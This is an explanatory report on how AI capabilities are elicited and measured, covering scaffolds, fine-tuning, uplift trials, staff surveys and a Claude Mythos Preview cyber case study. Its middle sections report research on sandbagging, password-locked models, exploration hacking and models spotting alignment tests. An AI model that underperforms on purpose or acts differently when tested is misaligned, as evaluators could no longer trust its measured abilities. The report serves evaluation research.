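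The transcripts suggest why the commercial products didn't win. People normally use them interactively, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still sometimes ended by offering to do more work for a user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

These results are compatible with the case of GPT-4 Turbo, which became far better at exploiting memory flaws with a better scaffold. Improving the scaffold may help a great deal when the first one is poor, but much less once a model can act, see what happened and try again. The best scaffold also depends on the model. In METR's preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so testing both models with only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one model.

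Test results now depend more on a model's budget of tokens, time or money than they used to. AISI reports that, until recently, a larger budget rarely changed results on cybersecurity tasks because models lost track of the task or couldn't recover from mistakes. When AISI later tested frontier models on seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models benefited more than older ones, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* (2026).

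A fixed budget can hide part of the gain from one model to the next. Suppose a larger budget raises the old model's score from 40% to 42% and the new model's from 50% to 65%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 23, so a test with only the small budget would show less than half of the improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the same point about the whole field, where raising the budget caps changes how fast the frontier appears to move. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited the result.

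### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning is the hardest method to interpret. If a model does badly on a task, then does well after training on a thousand solved examples, it may have had the skill all along or may have learned it from the examples. Both explanations could fit the same scores.

One way to tell whether training draws out an existing ability or teaches a new one is to limit how much the training can change. Language models have billions of parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a small number, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model fresh from pretraining and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across kinds of task and families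 of model, including reasoning models.

A hundred parameters at 16 bits each come to 200 bytes, about as much as a couple of sentences of text. Nobody could teach a beginner to program in two sentences, so most of the knowledge behind those gains must already have been in the model. Some of the gap may have a trivial cause, though, such as the format of the answers. A model that can work out the right answer but writes a paragraph where the grader expects a single letter will score badly until it learns to write the letter.

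Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model takes in from its training examples. Their formula uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, here measured in bits:

information absorbed = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first training example just before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second, and so on through all n examples. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The formula adds up how much worse the model was at each step than at the end.

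On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that gives every option equal probability has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose two models start there, train on 1,000 examples and finish at 0.1 bits. The first has a loss of 2 bits on the first example, 0.6 on the second and 0.1 on the rest, so it absorbs 1.9 + 0.5, or 2.4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.95 bits above its final level, so it absorbs about 950 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability already and needed only a little training to show it, while the second had to learn the material.

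The line between the two is not sharp. A model can learn a very simple new rule from a few bits, and the result depends on the training method as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, but a frontier model may behave less neatly. A low figure is still worrying whatever the explanation, because someone with access to the parameters could obtain the ability with few examples and little computing power.

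### Experiments where researchers hid the ability

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers don't know an ordinary model's full ability, so they can't tell whether elicitation has recovered all of it. They therefore create test models that perform below their ability unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and researchers judge each elicitation method by how close it gets to that score without the password.

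*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods of drawing out hidden ability from password-locked models and from "circuit-broken" models, which the researchers designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators have enough access to do it.

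Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a more realistic challenge. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to work out which were sandbagging. It classified only one model correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers.

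The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Training on other tasks, where the model had not been sandbagging, didn't restore it. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

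Failing to identify sandbagging models matters less when the aim is to measure ability, because an evaluator can train every model on a few correct answers and get a fair estimate for all of them. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that developed sandbagging on its own. Both sandbagging models in their study also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

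Two papers from 2026 tried to recover hidden ability by intervening inside the model. In one, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found a reason why steering, which changes a model's internal activity, had failed. Accuracy stayed low until the relevant activity crossed a threshold, then rose sharply. Earlier attempts had pushed the activity in the right direction but often not far enough. Le and colleagues instead set it to the level they had measured when the same model answered honestly.

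On 11 password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging responses were enough to find the right setting. A setting found with grade-school science questions also restored hidden knowledge on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. However, the setting didn't transfer to models that sandbagged because of a different kind of prompting or training, and the method failed on circuit-broken models. The method also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which evaluators of a real sandbagging model may not have or may not be able to identify.

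*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. In all four models studied, heads that normally worked together were less closely linked during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered some of the hidden ability. Training small adjustments to those heads recovered more.

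The table shows some of their results for password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
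| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than five examples in the prompt, which conflicts with the earlier findings. Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from MMLU, while the creators of these test models had used WMDP, so the training may have been too different from the final questions, as in Taylor's experiment with other tasks. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across five trials on the locked base model.

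No method worked best on every model. Writing the start of the model's answer for it worked very well on one circuit-broken model and badly on the other. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to sandbag, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator should therefore try several methods on every model and rely on the one that does best, after confirming the result on held-out tasks. *The Elicitation Game* also found signs that combining methods helps.

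Reinforcement learning can also fail to draw out hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models to resist it, successfully, on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on unrelated ones.

### When elicitation justifies an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that behavioural tests can ever establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats this as an empirical question. Its *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what would have to be true for tests to establish such a bound. It first distinguishes two dangers. People may get more out of the model than the testers did, and the model may do more by itself in real use than it did in the test.

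The first danger depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and they are probably more skilled. If such a team fails to draw out an ability, the terrorists will probably fail too. AISI similarly accounts for differences in attackers' technical ability, expertise and computing power. The team's result will become a weaker bound on what attackers can achieve as new techniques appear, but a company can repeat the test with those techniques if it keeps the model on its own servers. If it has published the parameters, no team's result can account for everything that researchers around the world may discover later.

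The second danger is harder to rule out. A company might fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. The result is an upper bound only if a model that would hold back in the final test also holds back during training, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty stops it from holding back in the final test too.

The first of these conditions can fail if there are few tasks. Suppose a company has ten tasks and uses five for training. If only the other five test the ability to collude with other AI systems, the model could hold back only on collusion, and training would never correct it. Taylor and colleagues saw the same problem when training on other tasks failed to bring out the hidden ability.

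Penalising poor work requires someone who can recognise good work or demonstrate it. That is difficult when the model is better than the people training it, or works differently. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training those agents to copy people might make them worse. Nor could anyone draw out a model's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis by showing it a human proof, because no human has proved it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstration if a program can check the result, but much dangerous work, such as persuading someone to reveal a secret, is hard to check automatically.

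The remaining condition is more plausible, because "don't hold back" is a simple rule that a model should learn from a few examples, as happened in Taylor's experiment. Redwood Research still sees ways this could fail. If a model holds back on only a few tasks in a large set, the penalty may be too weak to change it. An ability may also appear only during very long jobs, such as learning from a month of work, and developers may have no practical way to train for that directly.

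A company could instead argue that its model is unlikely to be sandbagging. It could show, for example, that the model's scores follow the trend of earlier models and that the model succeeds on easy problems and fails on hard ones. Hiding one skill would leave an odd gap in this pattern, and hiding many would give ordinary training more chances to correct the behavior. The argument is weak for skills whose normal level nobody knows, such as deceiving a monitor.

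Redwood Research also thought that the models of the time could barely work out a sandbagging strategy. This is less reassuring now, because METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) from tests of capability, often because a scenario looks fake.

Password experiments show only whether elicitation recovers an ability that researchers already know how to reveal. If no known method can bring out an ability, nobody can build an experiment around it. The test tasks may also be a poor guide to real ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that real conditions may allow approaches that the testers never tried, so safeguards have to cover more ability than a test has shown, by an uncertain margin.

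Redwood Research accepts that a company can add a safety margin for any ability its elicitation misses. The Mistral results suggest that the margin may have to be large. An evaluator who relied only on full fine-tuning would have recorded about 18% for the locked instruct model, but five examples in the prompt would have raised the score to 51%.

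## Trials, staff surveys and research records inside AI companies

People who use AI for difficult work in effect test the limits of its abilities every day. A programmer or researcher gives the model problems it may not be able to solve, tries another prompt or tool when it fails, and often knows enough to notice a wrong answer. The average user mostly sends requests that older models could already handle. Staff at AI companies are especially well placed to notice gains because they get new models before the public does and can spend far more on them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

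Employees' opinions are less reliable evidence than their work, because they know roughly how long a job took with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it. An uplift trial measures the difference by comparing people working with and without AI help.

### METR's trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date because it concerns models from early 2025, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust what people say about their own speed.

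METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out the possibility that it had no effect. METR believes the true saving was larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

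Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and three that take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 88 hours to about 31, a saving of 65%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

This bias gets worse as models improve, because people become less willing to give them up. A large gain in capability could leave the measured saving unchanged or reduce it. The problem was already present in the first trial, where one participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, according to his account in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

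METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away and makes the two trials harder to compare. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the method unreliable.

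METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the trial. But even more people would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent this, but those tasks may differ from their real work. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

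### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Trials also take time. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete all the core tasks needed to build a virus from scratch.

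This surprised most of the experts and forecasters whose predictions the researchers had collected, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. Models had been beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but evidently that didn't give beginners a large advantage in actual lab work.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anywhere from slightly harmful to very useful. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near one half, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 8 percentage points. A real benefit of 15 points would therefore reach statistical significance slightly less than half the time.

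The researchers published their results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then, at the pace METR was measuring, the longest time horizon had probably grown three- or fourfold since the trial's models came out. The Center for Global Development warns that some trials take two years or more, and that the model may no longer be available when they finish.

In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, proposes repeating such studies every six months. He says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them well, not the cost. Repeated trials would still be too slow to warn a company before a release, but they could show whether models with higher benchmark scores also make beginners more capable in a real laboratory.

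### Asking the staff

A survey takes days instead of months. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* lists 349 respondents.

Looking back, the respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. But in March 2025, developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, the answers partly reflect what people have read about AI.

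Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic reached that result. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

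Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later said that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again. Anthropic didn't question the people who had given low answers, so the follow-up could only lower the total. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

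The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule the danger level in or out, and the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Staff therefore knew that a high answer could mean stricter rules for their own employer. They may also have been inclined to give high answers, since people who build a product may overrate it.

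The small sample adds uncertainty. Even if all 16 had said no immediately, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed. Asking more people would narrow that range but wouldn't correct a mistake most of them shared. METR particularly doubts that people can judge the limits of a model they have barely used, and it asked Anthropic to say how long respondents had used the model.

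METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without reports of the model automating a whole field. Anthropic had expected staff surveys to become more ambiguous. In a later one, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind its productivity figures and how long people spent answering.

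### OpenAI's record of research tasks

Records of completed work don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in March and 46% in October. The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months.

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A company that tracked only the monitoring tasks would soon run into a ceiling effect, while the serving tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement.

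The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If these were the only two kinds, an average of 46% would mean that monitoring made up 39% of the tasks. Raising its share to 60% would lift the average to 57% even if the agents had not changed. The average can also understate improvement, if staff give better agents harder tasks. Reporting each kind of task separately, as OpenAI did for these two, avoids part of the problem. Repeating a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model would avoid more of it.

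The figures also suggest that the agents' 50% time horizon on this work was around three hours, far below the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into shared projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said the true gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller, because this figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

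Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies, though some METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His simplest formula is

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

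The speed of research also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that research speed is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. By this estimate, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The table shows how the result changes if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if coding took up less of the researchers' time.

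| Assumption | Useful code | Researcher's output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of time spent coding | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Same, but AI's code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 30% of time spent coding | 8× | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| 30% of time, and longer code | 4.4× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

The factor of 1.83 is a rough estimate from METR's first trial, where developers wrote more code when they could use AI. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise at Anthropic, where code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

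Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool to diagram a project. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable estimate of the gain in a researcher's output, but notes that it could be higher because AI probably helps with other work too. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 in the first row would become 3.2.

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's main finding in its study at Anthropic was that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this doesn't show what caused the change. To find out, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on computing power, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

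METR was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check that guess because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. The company told METR it made them to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say how much its conclusions depended on them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

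Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. The hidden evidence may be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the study mentioned hiring as a major cause. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic had blacked out what it was.

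The study also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

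In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so telling the public "not yet by a factor of 2" was more reassuring than Anthropic's own figures justified.

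## The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version on 24 February. The company did not release the model to the public, mainly because of its ability to hack. It instead set up Project Glasswing, in which companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft work to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers have tested this one model in enough ways to compare the different kinds of evidence directly.

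In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and staff opinions.

### Benchmarks with little room left

Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from four competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of this benchmark, so Cybench couldn't show any further gain, however large.

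Anthropic's automated AI research tasks did show a gain, because several have no maximum score. Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small language model 52-fold on average, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6. On a task that involved making a low-level program run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, so on that task changing the scaffold improved the result more than switching to the newer model did.

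The general benchmarks in the system card gave very different impressions of the size of the gain:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (academic knowledge in 14 languages) | 91.1% | 92.7% | up to 93.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% |
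| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |

On the USAMO, a mathematics competition for high-school students, Mythos Preview scored 55 points more than Opus 4.6 but only 2.4 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most of the gain over Opus 4.6 was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Someone comparing Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models would have mistaken it for a huge new leap in AI's mathematical ability.

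Another doubt about the programming gains is that models may have seen the solutions in training. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each answer with the official solution and estimate the probability that the answer came from memory. Leaving out the 8% to 15% of problems with the highest estimates narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. *How good is Mythos?*, a trend analysis from May 2026, points out that the median estimate was higher on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on SWE-bench Verified (35%), although SWE-bench Pro's creators had designed it to avoid leaked answers. Either more of SWE-bench Pro had leaked than people thought, or the estimates are unreliable.

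### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In CyberGym, a model is given a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to crash the program through that flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview's score was almost exactly in line with the earlier trend. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over it.

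Tests of exploit development gave a very different result. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack, in a test environment without the browser's main defences. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

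When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it published results for three models on the same tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, crash through the described flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| CyberGym, any crash | 95.7% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

On the item-response curve, the rise from 78.1% to 83.1% on CyberGym corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 units of ability, while the rise from 8.8% to 70.8% corresponds to about 3.2. The curve already accounts for the 100% limit on scores, so an ordinary ceiling effect can't explain why the CyberGym gain is only a tenth as large.

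The highest fair score on CyberGym is probably below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. Epoch also suspects that the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Mythos Preview crashed the program in 97.1% of tasks, so most of its failures were crashes through some other flaw. If the highest fair score were 85%, the gain on CyberGym would be about 1.4 units instead of 0.3. The remaining difference is probably because crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and Opus 4.8 could already crash programs.

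Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in the Firefox test used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials provide much less information than 250 separate problems would. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Harder tests soon covered many more flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough in April. ExploitBench, created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Mythos Preview gained complete control through 21 of them, and no other model did so through any of them with the same scaffold. On ExploitGym,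 a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. The gap is also far too large to be chance.

### Searching real software

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws in real programs because it had mostly saturated their benchmarks and couldn't have memorized flaws that nobody had reported. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic believed it had thousands of additional serious flaws to report. Hired experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

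Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unpublished findings so it could later prove it had already made them.

A count of flaws also depends on how hard people look, which is the larger difficulty. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 rate in April and 3.6 times in May. Some of the rise probably reflects the credits Anthropic offered for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in code someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program, so AISLE's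 result doesn't show that small models could have done the search.

cURL, the data-transfer tool, came close to a fair comparison because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there. One was real, with low severity, and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. But a tool that searches last has only the leftovers to find, so this result may understate what the model could have found in untouched code.

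Anthropic's own search of open-source projects keeps the effort roughly equal across models. It starts the model at thousands of entry points, without hints, and grades the worst crash the model can cause. In a later version with about 830 entry points, Mythos Preview caused a crash at 76.7% of them and Opus 4.8 at 61.5%. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program, the highest grade, on 12 targets, and Opus 4.8 on none. On this evidence, Mythos Preview was somewhat better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them.

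### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

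*How good is Mythos?* argues that this milestone makes the gain look larger than it was. Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, and the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. A gradual improvement can look like a breakthrough when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, it finishes 3% of its attempts, but at 96% per step it finishes 27%.

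AISI later received a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had done that before. With ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily differ by three successes on "The Last Ones", so the "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that such jumps don't always require a new release.

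AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. This horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. But Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited its tokens. AISI therefore could not measure how far above the trend it was.

These simulations had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But the model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI tried, so they understate what it could do.

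### The index, the staff and the biologists

Anthropic's capability index, AECI, rose faster with Mythos Preview than before. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model was used as the point where the pace changed. Anthropic cautioned that the model's score was uncertain because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for a model this strong. It also cautioned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

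The trend also included only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model five to seven months ahead of that trend. Using Epoch's public index, which covers every developer, it estimates a lead of one month, or two months after replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests. Both of these estimates have wide ranges, and the one-month estimate is consistent with no lead. As with the USAMO, much of the jump was Anthropic catching up with other developers or improving on its own earlier models, rather than a departure from the overall trend in AI progress.

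In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as it had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time. The fairest comparison is therefore with the Opus 4.6 answers before they were revised, when five of 16 staff had chosen one of the higher options. By that comparison, the survey shows no gain. Both groups were small and the questions may have differed, but the survey missed a large change, so it isn't much use as a warning.

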